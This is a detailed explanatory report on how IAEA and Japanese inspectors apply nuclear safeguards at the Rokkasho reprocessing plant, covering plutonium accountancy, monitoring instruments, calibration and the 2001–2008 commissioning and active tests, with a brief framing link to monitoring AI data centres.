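# Safeguards at Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant: the active tests, the long delay and the lessons for monitoring AI data centres

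## What Rokkasho does and what inspectors must detect

The Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant is a large chemical works in Aomori Prefecture, at the northern end of Japan's main island. It is designed to separate plutonium and leftover uranium from spent nuclear fuel so that reactors can use both again. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), a consortium of power utilities and nuclear firms, owns the plant and began building it in 1993. JNFL began trials with real spent fuel in 2006. By late summer 2026 the plant had not reached completion, the formal end of construction and inspection that must come before commercial reprocessing.

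Plutonium can also be used in bombs, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, checks that nobody diverts any of it to weapons, using measures called safeguards. The IAEA was able to install instruments at Rokkasho while the plant was being built, and it has had to keep them working through the trials and a very long delay. That history is relevant to the newer problem of installing treaty monitors in AI data centres before the centres run at full scale.

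### From spent fuel to powder and glass

Fuel reaches Rokkasho as assemblies, bundles of metal tubes with uranium oxide inside. Time in a reactor has turned roughly one per cent of the uranium into plutonium and a few per cent into fission products, the intensely radioactive fragments of split atoms. The assemblies go first into a storage pool. Durst, Therios and colleagues (2007), in *Advanced Safeguards Approaches for New Reprocessing Facilities*, a report from the US national laboratories, put the pool's capacity at 3,000 tonnes. That is nearly four years' supply for a plant with a design capacity of 800 tonnes a year. (The tonnes count only the uranium, plutonium and similar heavy metals in the fuel.)

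Each assembly moves from the pool into a shielded cell, where a machine shears it into short pieces. The pieces fall into a rotating dissolver full of hot nitric acid, which dissolves the fuel and leaves the metal casing behind as hollow pieces called hulls. A centrifuge removes fine solids from the liquid, which then flows into the input accountancy tank. There JNFL measures the volume and takes samples to find out how much plutonium each litre contains. Until this point, the only figure for the plutonium is a calculation by the power station that burned the fuel.

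The plant then separates the materials chemically using PUREX, a method in civilian use since the 1950s. The acid solution and an organic solvent flow past each other in opposite directions. Uranium and plutonium pass into the solvent, while the fission products stay in the acid. Further rounds of the same kind separate the plutonium from the uranium. Evaporators then concentrate the plutonium solution, and JNFL measures it again in an output accountancy tank.

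JNFL mixes this plutonium nitrate solution one to one with uranium nitrate and heats the mixture until it becomes mixed oxide (MOX), a powder that is about half plutonium. It does this because a nuclear agreement between Japan and the United States prohibits extracting plutonium by itself, according to *Step 3 of Active Tests Begins at Rokkasho*, an article in Nuke Info Tokyo, the newsletter of the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power. The mixing makes only a limited difference to inspectors. In the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready would need one to three weeks to turn either pure plutonium compounds or fresh MOX into metal bomb parts, with mixtures towards the slower end. Plutonium still in spent fuel would take one to three months, so reprocessing removes most of the delay.

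The fission products leave the process as high-level liquid waste. Engineers dry the waste, mix it with molten glass and pour the mixture into stainless steel canisters, as World Nuclear News' *Vitrification line tested for Japanese waste* described. This step, called vitrification, matters for safeguards as well as safe disposal because a little plutonium always ends up in the waste. The IAEA can stop tracking that plutonium only when it is practically irretrievable, so tracking must continue until the liquid has been turned into glass.

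### Who is involved

JNFL runs the plant and keeps its nuclear accounts. According to its brochure, the company also operates a uranium enrichment plant and several waste facilities in the same village. The Japanese government forwards JNFL's accounts to the IAEA and has its own safeguards inspectors, who work with a technical body, the Nuclear Material Control Center. The IAEA then verifies the accounts independently, under the agreement that places all of Japan's nuclear material under safeguards. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which Japan set up after the Fukushima accident of 2011, is responsible for safety.

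The two sets of inspectors share much of their equipment. Naito (2006), in *Nonproliferation Policy and Safeguards R&D Initiatives in Japan*, a presentation from the Nuclear Material Control Center, gave efficiency as the reason and listed a joint on-site laboratory among the shared facilities. But sharing could let JNFL see the inspectors' readings before handing in its own figures, and adjust the figures to match. For this reason, Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, a review of the Rokkasho project for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, insisted that neither the operator nor the state should normally receive IAEA data until the operator has made its declaration. They also found that proving shared equipment trustworthy had cost so much that separate instruments might have been cheaper.

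### Why liquid plutonium is hard to check

At most reactors, fuel assemblies carry identity numbers and stay whole, so inspectors can count them and check that each is genuine. The IAEA classes such a site as an item facility. The records should match the count exactly, and any difference points to a problem, such as an accounting mistake.

Inspectors at Rokkasho can count the spent fuel assemblies in the pool, but not once the shears have cut them up. The plutonium is then handled as a liquid and later as a powder, in what the IAEA calls a bulk handling facility. To work out how much plutonium a liquid contains, inspectors have to know its volume and concentration, and each measurement carries an error. Some of the material cannot be measured directly. Evaporators and extraction columns run continuously, so JNFL has to estimate their contents from models. Residues, known as hold-up, stick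 to pipes, filters and vessel walls and may not come out until the plant is dismantled.

*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) gives an example from Tokai, the smaller plant that preceded Rokkasho. In January 2003 Japan acknowledged a cumulative gap of 206 kg between the plutonium that power stations were thought to have sent to Tokai and the amount the plant had measured. A few months later the government attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to hulls and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, doubted that anyone could know those components so precisely. Nothing in the episode suggests theft, but it shows how large a discrepancy can build up from ordinary causes, even at a plant an eighth the size of Rokkasho.

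Safeguards are even harder to apply at the newer plant because of its scale and the radiation, which prevents inspectors from walking up to a tank of dissolved spent fuel and looking inside. Naito named four difficulties there: the large throughput, the continuous processing, the automation of tasks such as sampling, and the limited access for inspectors.

### The material balance

The basic tool is bookkeeping. At the start and end of a period, usually a year, JNFL measures all the plutonium in a defined part of the plant. In between, it records everything that enters and leaves. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the difference between what the books say should be there at the end and what the measurements find:

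MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Suppose the plant runs at its full capacity of about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. It starts the year with 200 kg in process, receives 8,000 kg, sends out 7,990 kg as product and measured waste, and ends with 190 kg. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is then 200 + 8,000 − 7,990 − 190, or 20 kg.

Whether a MUF of 20 kg is worrying depends on the significant quantity and the measurement uncertainty. The significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which a state could make one nuclear explosive. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg for plutonium, which includes unavoidable manufacturing losses. By that measure, 20 kg is enough for two and a half bombs. For measurement uncertainty, the IAEA expects a standard deviation of 1% when the operator of a plutonium reprocessing plant closes a balance, and 1% of 8,000 kg is 80 kg.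 A MUF of 20 kg is well within that range, as is a MUF of minus 20 kg, which would be an apparent gain of plutonium.

Inspectors therefore need a threshold for raising an alarm. If they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, the threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, or about 132 kg. A real loss of exactly 132 kg would cross it only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. To be detected with 95% probability, a loss must exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations. The total is about 3.3 standard deviations of 80 kg each, which is 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

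By the same arithmetic, the loss that matters most, 8 kg, would raise the chance of an alarm from the annual balance only from 5% to about 6%. To detect that loss with 95% probability, JNFL would have to close its yearly balance to within about 0.03%, which is some thirty times better than the IAEA's standard.

Lyman reported a very similar figure from a 1990 paper by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who put the minimum detectable loss at Rokkasho at 246 kg. An assumed throughput of about 7.5 tonnes would explain the small difference. Both results depend on the 1% error. The IAEA derived that standard in the 1970s from experience at the plants of that time, so it is an expectation for plants of this type, not a measurement of Rokkasho's own performance. Better instruments could reduce the error, but even if they halved it, the yearly accounts would reliably reveal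 only losses of at least 132 kg, more than sixteen significant quantities.

The IAEA also aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of separated plutonium within a month, so an annual material balance may come eleven months too late.

### What the IAEA adds to the accounts

Ehinger and Johnson wrote that experts had always recognised that the available measurements could not statistically detect the diversion of one significant quantity from a commercial-scale plant. An international forum of more than fifty experts worked on the problem from 1988 to 1992, before construction began. The IAEA based its approach on the forum's recommendations, keeping the yearly material balance and adding other measures.

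If the error is about 1% of the material that has passed through since the last balance, more frequent balances make the error smaller in kilograms. Spread 8 tonnes evenly over a year and about 667 kg passes through in a month, for a detectable loss of 22 kg, or nearly three significant quantities. In ten days only about 219 kg passes through, and the detectable loss falls to roughly 7 kg, less than one significant quantity. Monthly balances had been enough at smaller plants, but Durst and colleagues recorded that the IAEA concluded they would miss its goal at Rokkasho and moved to a balance every seven to ten days. This technique is called near-real-time accountancy. In *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1*, an IAEA conference talk, Richet (2014) gave the same weakness of standard accounting as the reason for using it at four large plutonium plants on the Tokai site.

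The 7 kg figure is optimistic, though. A plant that produced its annual output in 200 working days would process 400 kg in ten days, which raises the figure to 13 kg. JNFL also cannot stop and empty the plant every ten days, so it must estimate what is in the columns and evaporators as they run. The error in that estimate does not shrink when the period is shorter. A 5% false-alarm rate for each balance would mean nearly two false alarms a year. Someone who took 1 kg every ten days would stay far below each threshold but collect four significant quantities in a year.

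Near-real-time accountancy also works only if someone acts on the figures. In 2001 the operator of Thorp, a British plant of about Rokkasho's size, and its European inspectors declared the method "fully operational" there. Yet a broken pipe later leaked dissolved fuel containing some 190 kg of plutonium, and the plant's safeguards staff took eight months to spot the discrepancy, in March 2005. Lyman took the case as evidence that the method had not delivered what its users promised. The leak was not a diversion, and the accounts did give the first warning, before the safety alarms, but eight months is far longer than the one-month goal for detection.

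Unattended monitoring covers the time between balances. Its instruments record continuously with no inspector present, and at Rokkasho they track the solution in 92 vessels. In most of these vessels, air bubbles through a tube that reaches down into the liquid, and the pressure needed to push the air out depends on the liquid's depth and density. When one tank empties into another, the second should fill by the same amount, and software compares each transfer with its expected pattern. In the powder section, 142 neutron detectors on the sealed process boxes give a running estimate of the plutonium inside. The instruments also send state-of-health data, which show whether the equipment is working, so that the IAEA can learn of a failure or tampering in time to respond.

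Inspectors cannot easily measure traces of plutonium in waste canisters filled with highly radioactive glass. Instead, detectors count neutrons from curium, another element in spent fuel, and software calculates the amount of plutonium from the ratio of plutonium to curium. This works only if the ratio stays about the same from the dissolver to the waste, an assumption that Durst and colleagues described as open to question.

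Cameras cover the places where plutonium sits or moves as countable objects. Rokkasho has about seventy camera systems, including twelve cameras above the storage pools and six under water that inspectors use to confirm that transport casks leave empty. Inspectors use the cameras mainly to confirm that earlier measurements still hold. If nobody has touched a measured canister, they don't need to measure it again. Reviewing the pictures takes so much time that Ehinger and Johnson recommended fewer cameras at future plants.

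Seals do the same job for doors, lids and equipment. A seal reveals an entry afterwards rather than preventing it, because nobody can open the container without breaking the seal or leaving a trace. The IAEA uses simple metal seals with unique numbers and markings, and electronic seals that log every opening. In the MOX store at Rokkasho, it combines a seal on the back door with cameras and neutron detectors so that a single failure does not leave the powder unmonitored.

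Sampling lets inspectors measure the plutonium without relying on JNFL's chemists. On the inspectors' schedule, a small evacuated vial travels through a pneumatic tube to a sampling bench, where a needle fills it with solution, and then to the joint laboratory. The IAEA's own sensors track the vial along the way, because even an accurate analysis would be worthless if the sample had been swapped. Lyman wrote that the IAEA shares this laboratory with the plant's operator, but both American reports name the Japanese state's inspectorate as the partner, which would compromise the IAEA's independence less. JNFL also has its own laboratory, which analyses thousands of samples for process control and accounting, according to *Technical Review of Operator's Destructive Analyses at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2014). Inspectors have to assess the quality of that work too.

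People disagree about how far these measures close the gap. Durst and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the IAEA's Rokkasho project, held that accountancy and the added measures could together meet the goal. Lyman, writing before any spent fuel had entered the process, said he had seen no status report that made this claim for Rokkasho. Only the material balance yields a probability, and there is no agreed way to convert seventy camera systems and a set of seals into a percentage and add it on. Ehinger and Johnson described the aim of the extra measures as assurance of "Operations as Declared", which is a judgement about the whole pattern of evidence. Such a judgement can be sound, and a diverter would have to falsify many independent records at once to defeat it. But it depends heavily on working instruments and on inspectors knowing what normal operation looks like.

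### The four stages of testing

JNFL commissioned the plant in stages, each using a more hazardous material than the last. *Current status of active tests at Rokkasho reprocessing plant*, a paper by the company's engineers, lists the materials as water and steam, chemical products, depleted uranium and spent fuel.

The water test came at the end of construction and checked that individual pieces of equipment worked. In the chemical test, JNFL ran nitric acid and other process chemicals through the plant, still without any radioactive material. The uranium test used depleted uranium, which is only weakly radioactive and behaves chemically much like the uranium in spent fuel. The last stage, the active test, used real spent fuel. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Active Tests at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* dates the start of the chemical test to September 2002, the uranium test to December 2004 and the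 active test to 31 March 2006.

This order helps the builder, who would rather find a leak with water than with dissolved fuel. It also helps inspectors, because during the cold stages, before spent fuel was introduced, people could still enter the shielded cells, set up calibration equipment beside the tanks and trace the pipes by eye. After that, the cells were too radioactive to enter.

Depleted uranium contains no fission products to remove and no plutonium to separate, so JNFL could test those steps, and the treatment of the resulting waste, only with spent fuel. According to Nuke Info Tokyo's *Rokkasho*, JNFL planned to process 430 tonnes in the active test, first to check individual equipment and then to run the whole plant much as it would in commercial service. Inspectors could check a tank's pressure gauge with water, but the IAEA's neutron detectors in the powder and waste sections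 had no plutonium or curium to measure until the fourth stage.

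## Testing the monitors before spent fuel arrived, 2001–2006

JNFL had virtually finished building the plant by 2001 and cut the first spent fuel in April 2006. In between, the IAEA and Japan's own inspectors brought their monitors into use in stages as JNFL tested the plant. The storage pool had been receiving spent fuel since December 1999, according to *Safeguards System of the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (Fujimaki, 2006), a Japanese-language paper from JNFL. Instruments at the pool therefore had real fuel to measure, while those in the process buildings had water, then acid, then depleted uranium.

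### Checking the plant against its drawings

An undeclared pipe could carry plutonium past every measuring point, so inspectors first had to confirm that JNFL had built what it had declared. After a trial visit in September 1999, they began the checks in February 2000, starting with the building where the fuel is cut and dissolved. By October 2006 they had made 58 visits, about one every six weeks.

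Ehinger and Johnson acknowledged that inspectors could not check everything. The IAEA ranked the plant's features by their importance to safeguards, checked the most important ones completely and took only a light random sample of the least important. A builder could alter something in a shielded cell after the inspectors had left, so they repeated some checks at random just before workers closed each cell for good. They also traced and documented the critical pipes. Even so, Ehinger and Johnson admitted that the effort to keep an unbroken record of what inspectors had verified did not always succeed.

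At the IAEA's request, the European Union's Joint Research Centre developed a laser rangefinder that records the inside of a cell as a three-dimensional digital model. Comparing a second scan with the first would reveal any change, to millimetre accuracy according to the European Commission. The inspectors recorded a baseline scan, but repeating it required someone to put the instrument back in the cell, and at the end of 2009 the instrument still needed modification for use in contaminated areas.

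### Measuring tanks with clean liquid

JNFL had hundreds of vessels to calibrate. The IAEA judged that slightly fewer than a hundred mattered for safeguards and took part in calibrating those. Technicians added known volumes of liquid to a tank, recording the pressure in its measuring tubes after each addition, until they had a curve linking pressure to volume. They needed the curve because coils, pipes and sloping floors take up space inside the tank, so depth alone does not give the volume.

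For the most important vessels, inspectors followed three complete rounds of filling. For the next group, they watched at least one round and recorded the data themselves, and for the rest they worked out their own calibration curves from JNFL's data. The work was slow and often done inside cells that would later be sealed. Any later recalibration would have to add liquid from outside the cell, through pipes that the first calibration had not necessarily used. If the new curve differed from the old one, inspectors would have to work out whether the tank or the method had changed. Ehinger and Johnson recommended that future plants have permanent calibration equipment, used from the start.

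The worst fault they described from this period was in the input accountancy tank, where JNFL first measures the dissolved fuel. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010), a follow-up paper on the same project, records that the Japanese had built an exact copy of the tank at a demonstration facility before installing the real one. The installed tank had sheaths around its measuring tubes to hold them steady while the solution was mixed. Cold commissioning, which ended in January 2006, showed that air bubbling from the tubes was collecting under the sheaths and producing false pressure readings. The IAEA asked for a change, and JNFL cut the sheaths away, which took a great deal of money and time.

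The physics explains why the IAEA insisted. The depth of liquid above the end of a tube is

depth = pressure ÷ (density × gravitational acceleration)

This holds only if the air escapes at the end of the tube. A trapped pocket moves the boundary between air and liquid, so the gauge gives the depth of the wrong point. In a straight-sided tank filled to four metres, an error of one centimetre would be 0.25% of the volume. It would not average out, because it would be much the same in every batch. Over a year's throughput of 8 tonnes of plutonium, it would come to 20 kg, or two and a half significant quantities. The accounts would have been wrong from the first day, even though nobody had stolen anything. Once dissolved fuel had passed through the tank, the same repair would have meant cutting metal in a highly radioactive cell.

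During commissioning, once the measuring systems were working, the uncertainty in volume for the twelve most important process vessels fell to ±0.05%. On 8 tonnes, that is 4 kg. The IAEA's 1% standard allows 80 kg for the whole balance, so most of the allowance was left for sampling, chemical analysis and the material that nobody can measure directly.

### The chemical tests and the path of the signals

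JNFL ran the chemical tests from September 2002 to December 2003. The tests used no nuclear material, so inspectors had nothing to account for, but moving acid between tanks was enough to exercise most of the equipment for monitoring solutions.

The twelve key vessels have high-accuracy pressure instruments separate from JNFL's own. For eighty others, the inspectors take a copy of the signal from JNFL's sensors. Both sets of signals go to the inspectors' computer. Fujimaki's plant diagram marks the vessels whose liquid volume the system records every three minutes. To correctly record acid moving from one tank to the next, the system needs two working sensors, two intact cables, matching clocks and the right tank names in the software. A cold transfer can reveal a fault in any of these. It can't show how much plutonium a litre contains, because the pressure gauges never measure that.

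An inspector who relies on a signal copied from JNFL's sensor has to know that nobody altered it before it reached the inspectors' equipment. Ehinger and Johnson listed several ways to check, including portable pressure gauges, cable testers, and comparison with readings from neighbouring tanks. All of these are easier to use before a plant contains radioactive liquid. Most of the installed systems had few or no features for proving their data genuine, and adding them afterwards was one reason sharing was so expensive. The IAEA had planned to share JNFL's machine for measuring plutonium in certain waste drums, but could not justify the expense of authenticating it and used a separate gamma-ray detector instead.

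It was also late to ask for changes to the plant's design. Shirley Johnson, who had worked on the project at the IAEA, told Cohen in the interview *Safeguards for Reprocessing* that the French design on which Rokkasho was based was "pretty much cast in stone". JNFL's contracts made changes difficult, and when the IAEA first received the drawings, it could not yet say what it needed.

### The uranium tests

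JNFL announced the start of the uranium tests on 21 December 2004 and finished them by 22 January 2006. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Uranium trials begin at Rokkasho* gave the planned quantities as 26 tonnes of depleted uranium powder and 27 tonnes of dummy fuel.

Depleted uranium is nuclear material under Japan's safeguards agreement, so JNFL now had to declare what was in the main process and inspectors had to verify it. The Nuclear Material Control Center's brochure (2025) says the joint laboratory began operating on 20 December 2004, the day before the uranium tests began, while an account published by the NRA dates joint operation with the IAEA from 2005. With uranium solutions, inspectors could test every step in handling a sample, from the empty vial to the analysis and the comparison with JNFL's figure.

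The sampling system could not draw from many vessels at once, so inspectors could not take enough random samples at a single monthly cut-off to verify the inventory. JNFL planned and simulated the procedure at length, but the system remained too inflexible. The IAEA therefore changed its plan and spread the work over about three smaller rounds a month. This was a practical reason for the ten-day balance, in addition to the statistical one.

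JNFL also used this stage to test the shearing machine and the dissolver. Tests with dummy fuel could show whether the cameras around the shears covered the right area and whether an identity number was legible, but they could not check the combined camera and radiation units on the same route, because those units confirm that a passing object is spent fuel by detecting its neutrons and gamma rays.

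The schedule limited the rehearsal further. Nuke Info Tokyo reported that JNFL was short of time, so it would test building by building and fit many temporary pipes that it would later remove. Uranium tested this way does not flow continuously through the whole plant, and near-real-time accountancy depends on that continuous flow. Temporary pipes also change a plant that inspectors have already checked, so the inspectors have reason to confirm that JNFL has removed them.

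Even this mild contamination was expensive to reverse. The newsletter, which opposed the tests, cited estimates that disposing of the plant would cost 0.45 trillion yen once uranium had entered it and 1.55 trillion yen once it had operated.

### What had to wait for plutonium

Testing a neutron detector with a small sealed radioactive source can confirm only that the detector counts and that its signal arrives. Its reading beside a process box full of powder will depend on the powder's shape and moisture, and on neutrons from the boxes on either side. Ehinger and Johnson's appendix describes the installed systems in enough detail to work out which instruments were in this position when the cold stages ended.

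| Instrument | What its reading depends on | What the cold tests lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors on drums of hulls | Neutrons from curium, and the ratio of curium to plutonium in the dissolved fuel | Real hulls and dissolved fuel |
| Detectors on glass canisters | Neutrons from curium; the balance of slow and fast neutrons, which shows that no watery liquid remains | Vitrified waste from spent fuel |
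| Detectors on crates of solid waste | Neutrons from curium, and a separate ratio for each building the waste comes from | The ratios, which had to come from the active test |
| 142 detectors in the powder section | Neutrons from plutonium in the process boxes | Known amounts of plutonium for calibration |
| Measuring station for MOX canisters | Neutrons, gamma rays and weight | MOX powder, though ordinary weights could test the scale |

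The list covers nearly all the equipment for measuring plutonium once it is powder or waste. Inspectors could install these instruments, connect them and check their cabling, but could not fully calibrate them until the plant was already handling plutonium.

JNFL's formulas for the contents of its extraction columns and plutonium evaporator had a similar weakness. The company had developed them by building scale models of both. This was probably the best preparation available, but it did not show how well the formulas would fit the full-size equipment.

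### A late data system

The computer system for combining the monitoring data was late. It had to collect readings from more than fifty measuring and monitoring systems as well as the cameras, compare them with JNFL's declarations and alert inspectors to discrepancies. Ehinger and Johnson wrote that work on it had started "much too late". JNFL had to change the format of its declarations and how it sent them, and both changes were costly. In their later paper, Ehinger and Johnson criticised JNFL, the Japanese authorities and the IAEA for all designing data systems only when the plant was almost built.

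The delay mattered because the approach relied on automation. Johnson told Cohen that the system would replace four or five inspectors during full operation. ATOMICA's *Safeguards at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2007), an entry in a Japanese nuclear encyclopedia, put the total inspection effort at close to a third of what the methods used at Tokai would have required. With so few inspectors planned, reviewing the records by hand would have been a poor substitute. However, Ehinger and Johnson did not name any detector that was missing when JNFL cut the first fuel.

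### Permission to start

The IAEA, which does not license reprocessing plants, needed a facility attachment before fuel entered the process. This is an agreed set of rules that applies a country's safeguards agreement to one particular plant. JNFL had submitted its first design questionnaire for the main plant in 1993. The attachment came into force in January 2004, a month after the chemical tests ended and eleven months before uranium arrived. Under the arrangements that Fujimaki described, the plant has five accounting areas, a monthly check of the plutonium inventory and a full physical inventory at least every fourteen months.

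The IAEA and Japan also had to agree how to share equipment and still reach separate conclusions. Nearly all the data would go into one inspection database, and each side would take what it needed and evaluate it separately. ATOMICA singled out the joint laboratory's written procedures as important, because each side needed independent data from the same instruments.

Japan made the decision to begin the active test. The central government approved it, and the governor of Aomori then had to consent before the prefecture, the village and JNFL signed a safety agreement. Japan had promised in 1997 to hold no surplus plutonium, so the test also depended politically on a plan for using what Rokkasho would separate. The power companies published one, and the Atomic Energy Commission accepted it on 24 January 2006. In *Letter to IAEA* (2006), Green Action and two other campaign groups objected that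 the plan gave no clear dates for using the plutonium and included a reactor that did not exist. They urged the IAEA to tell Japan that starting the test was inappropriate, but the test went ahead.

The active test began only 68 days after the uranium tests ended. Nuke Info Tokyo reported that the government had approved the plan for the active test before JNFL finished its report on the uranium tests, contrary to the Nuclear Safety Commission's policy of confirming each stage before the next. The newsletter attributed the hurry partly to money, because starting on 31 March, the last day of the financial year, qualified JNFL for 52.9 billion yen in reprocessing payments. It reported that JNFL only moved one fuel assembly that day, from its rack in the pool to a position in front of the shears. AREVA, the French company whose plant at La Hague was the model for Rokkasho, announced that the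 shears cut the first assembly on 1 April (AREVA 2006).

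## Monitoring the active tests, 2006–2008

IAEA inspectors started their inspection regime on 31 March 2006, the day JNFL moved its first fuel assembly towards the shears. From then on, they had to verify real plutonium while still calibrating many of the instruments they needed to do so.

### Five steps in three years

JNFL planned to process 430 tonnes of fuel in five steps and to finish by July 2007. Nuke Info Tokyo published the breakdown. The fuel came from pressurised water reactors (PWRs) and boiling water reactors (BWRs), the two main types in Japan. But JNFL kept cutting and dissolving fuel until 2008, as Ueda, Hasegawa and colleagues (2024) recorded in *Environmental Radioactivity during Active Testing at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*.

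| Step | Planned fuel | Planned length | Actual course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 tonnes PWR | 2 months | 31 March to 26 June 2006 |
| 2 | 50 tonnes PWR, 10 tonnes BWR | 4 months | 12 August to 6 December 2006 |
| 3 | 20 tonnes PWR, 50 tonnes BWR | 5 months | 29 January to April 2007 |
| 4 | 110 tonnes PWR | 3 months | Began 31 August 2007 |
| 5 | 160 tonnes BWR | 3 months | Fuel cutting ended in 2008 |

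The first three steps tested individual machines on fairly small amounts of fuel, beginning with old and lightly used assemblies. The last two were meant to come close to commercial conditions. Engineers measure how heavily a reactor has used its fuel by burn-up, the heat the fuel has given off in megawatt-days per tonne. Just over half the fuel in step 1 had cooled for about twenty years and had a burn-up of only 12,000 to 17,000 megawatt-days per tonne, while the plan for steps 4 and 5 called for 45,000.

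Starting with low-burn-up fuel that had cooled for a long time made sense for safety, but it made the waste detectors harder to calibrate. These detectors count neutrons from curium, which builds up steeply with burn-up. As a rule of thumb, neutron output rises with about the fourth power of burn-up, so fuel at a third of the burn-up emits roughly one-eightieth of the neutrons. Twenty years of cooling halves that. The first hulls therefore gave a much weaker signal than the detectors would later have to measure.

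The first problems occurred in the analysis building, where JNFL measures the uranium and plutonium in samples from the whole plant. On 20 May 2006, a 35-year-old subcontractor who was handling a sample without a mask breathed in plutonium. JNFL discovered this two days later and estimated the dose at 0.014 millisieverts over fifty years, less than one per cent of what a person receives from natural sources in a year. On 24 June, a 19-year-old subcontractor, also without a mask, left the room next door with contamination on both gloves and one leg, and a nasal swab showed traces of plutonium. After further tests, JNFL concluded that this worker had no internal exposure. Nuke Info Tokyo objected that those tests would miss particles lodged deep in the lungs.

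The exposures were small, but the building matters to safeguards because JNFL relies on chemical analysis done there to determine how much plutonium a tank contains. Fujimaki noted that the inspectors' joint laboratory is in a corner of the same building. Nuke Info Tokyo reported that JNFL spent the first month and a half of step 2 retraining its analysts and testing the accuracy of their work, so the laboratory had produced the plutonium figures for step 1 before this retraining.

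JNFL began cutting fuel for step 2 on 18 August, and the next day something lodged in the shearing machine. According to CNIC's *First MOX Powder Produced at Rokkasho*, the company had cut only six assemblies, about three tonnes, by the end of September. It restarted on 2 October and at times reached 4.8 tonnes a day, the most it expected to cut in full operation. It began collecting mixed oxide on 2 November, and by 16 November it had sealed the first powder in a canister and sent it to the store, according to World Nuclear News' *First Japanese mixed oxide powder produced*. By the end of the step it had made 212 kg of the powder.

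After each of the first two steps, JNFL had to wait while national and local authorities reviewed its results. The schedule contained no such pause after step 3, but the tests stopped there because a cover-up of errors in earthquake-resistance calculations came to light in April 2007 (Sawai, 2007, *Active Tests Recommence at Rokkasho*). The errors affected the shearing machine and spent-fuel handling equipment, among other things. JNFL finished reinforcing the equipment on 17 August. On 31 August the governor and the mayor announced their "understanding", and step 4 began at once. JNFL moved the start of full operation to February 2008, which Sawai counted as the eleventh revision of the schedule.

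The repairs also mattered to the inspectors, because JNFL was altering equipment in a plant they had already compared with its drawings. The shearing machine had by then cut roughly 160 tonnes of spent fuel, so nobody could inspect the area around it as freely as before the tests. The IAEA's *Research and Development Programme for Nuclear Verification 2008–2009* set 2008, the year after these repairs, for drafting procedures to check the plant's design during operation.

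### From the pool to the input tank

A batch starts as assemblies with identity numbers. The 109 PWR assemblies that JNFL cut in step 2 weighed 50 tonnes in total, or about 460 kg each. Each would have contained roughly 4 kg of plutonium, so two would make up one significant quantity. The BWR assemblies were much lighter, so it would take five or six of them.

Inspectors checked every assembly as it arrived. Ehinger and Johnson described eight neutron detectors and eight gamma detectors in the canals where workers unload the transport casks. The detectors are arranged so that inspectors can tell which way an object is moving. Spent fuel gives off neutrons and gamma rays, but used metal parts, such as the channel boxes that enclose BWR assemblies, give off only gamma rays. An assembly on JNFL's list that produced no neutrons would be an obvious discrepancy. Inspectors also use the underwater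 cameras to confirm that nobody has put shielding in front of the detectors.

On its way to the shears, the assembly passes four units, each with a camera, a neutron detector and an ionisation chamber, which measures gamma radiation. Each line also has a radiation-hardened camera aimed at its shearing machine. But inspectors relied on JNFL's own cameras to read the assembly's identity number, and the IAEA had no technical proof that these pictures were genuine. A false picture would still have had to match the IAEA's record of movements from the pool, which made this weakness less serious.

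Once the shears cut an assembly, inspectors can no longer track it by its identity number. The jam of August 2006 must have made this stage harder to monitor, because inspectors could neither count the stuck fragments as assemblies nor measure them as a solution. Until JNFL cleared the fragments, the input tank would have held less plutonium than the cut assemblies should have yielded, even without any diversion.

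Inspectors measured each batch at the input tank with their own pressure instruments and took a sample. The pressure method depends on a steady flow of air through the measuring tubes, so extra sensors monitored the airflow in this tank and the output tank.

The sample travelled to the joint laboratory at about 20 metres a second. The plant has 23 sampling benches in six buildings, and each can draw from up to 24 vessels. Sensors recorded the travel time of every vial the inspectors sent, so a detour would show up as a late arrival. The joint laboratory and the IAEA's own laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, share the analysis of the agency's samples (Raptis, Duhamel and colleagues, 2013).

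Inspectors then had to compare the result with the power station's calculated figure, and the two rarely agree exactly. At Tokai, the IAEA studied years of these differences and found a characteristic bias for each type of reactor. It then developed a method that compares the reprocessing plant's measurements with the fuel manufacturer's data instead of the reactor's calculation. Ehinger and Johnson included this method among the strengthened measures for Rokkasho. But inspectors can recognise an unusual difference more easily when they have years of ordinary ones to compare it with, and in 2006 Rokkasho had no such history.

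### Solution and powder

From the input tank onwards, inspectors followed the liquid mainly by its volume and density, using software to check each transfer between tanks. Suppose the measured volume falls by 1,000 litres in one tank and rises by 990 litres in the next. If both measurements are accurate to 0.05%, their combined uncertainty is about 0.7 litres, much less than the 10-litre gap.

The software would raise an alarm, but a gap like this could have many causes, such as liquid left in a pipe or a partly blocked measuring tube. An inspector would open the detailed record, look at neighbouring tanks and compare the transfer with JNFL's declared schedule. If that did not explain the gap, the inspector could ask for a short-notice sample or visit. For the eighty vessels monitored through JNFL's less accurate industrial sensors, the software would have had to allow a wider margin or raise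 more false alarms.

About every ten days, JNFL declared how much plutonium was in process, choosing a moment when most of it was in tanks that inspectors could measure. The inspectors took samples from some of these tanks and calculated the near-real-time balance. Each month they also checked the accounting records and reviewed the camera pictures. Fujimaki explained that for the annual inventory, JNFL would first wash out the shearing and dissolving section so that no nuclear material remained there to measure.

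Inspectors had one more check on the chemistry, which Johnson and Ehinger called "flow sheet verification". The operator declares the route that a chosen element should take through the process, and inspectors check whether it does. At Rokkasho they applied this to neptunium, a heavy metal that forms in reactor fuel. If JNFL had changed the chemistry to send plutonium somewhere undeclared, the neptunium might well have moved too.

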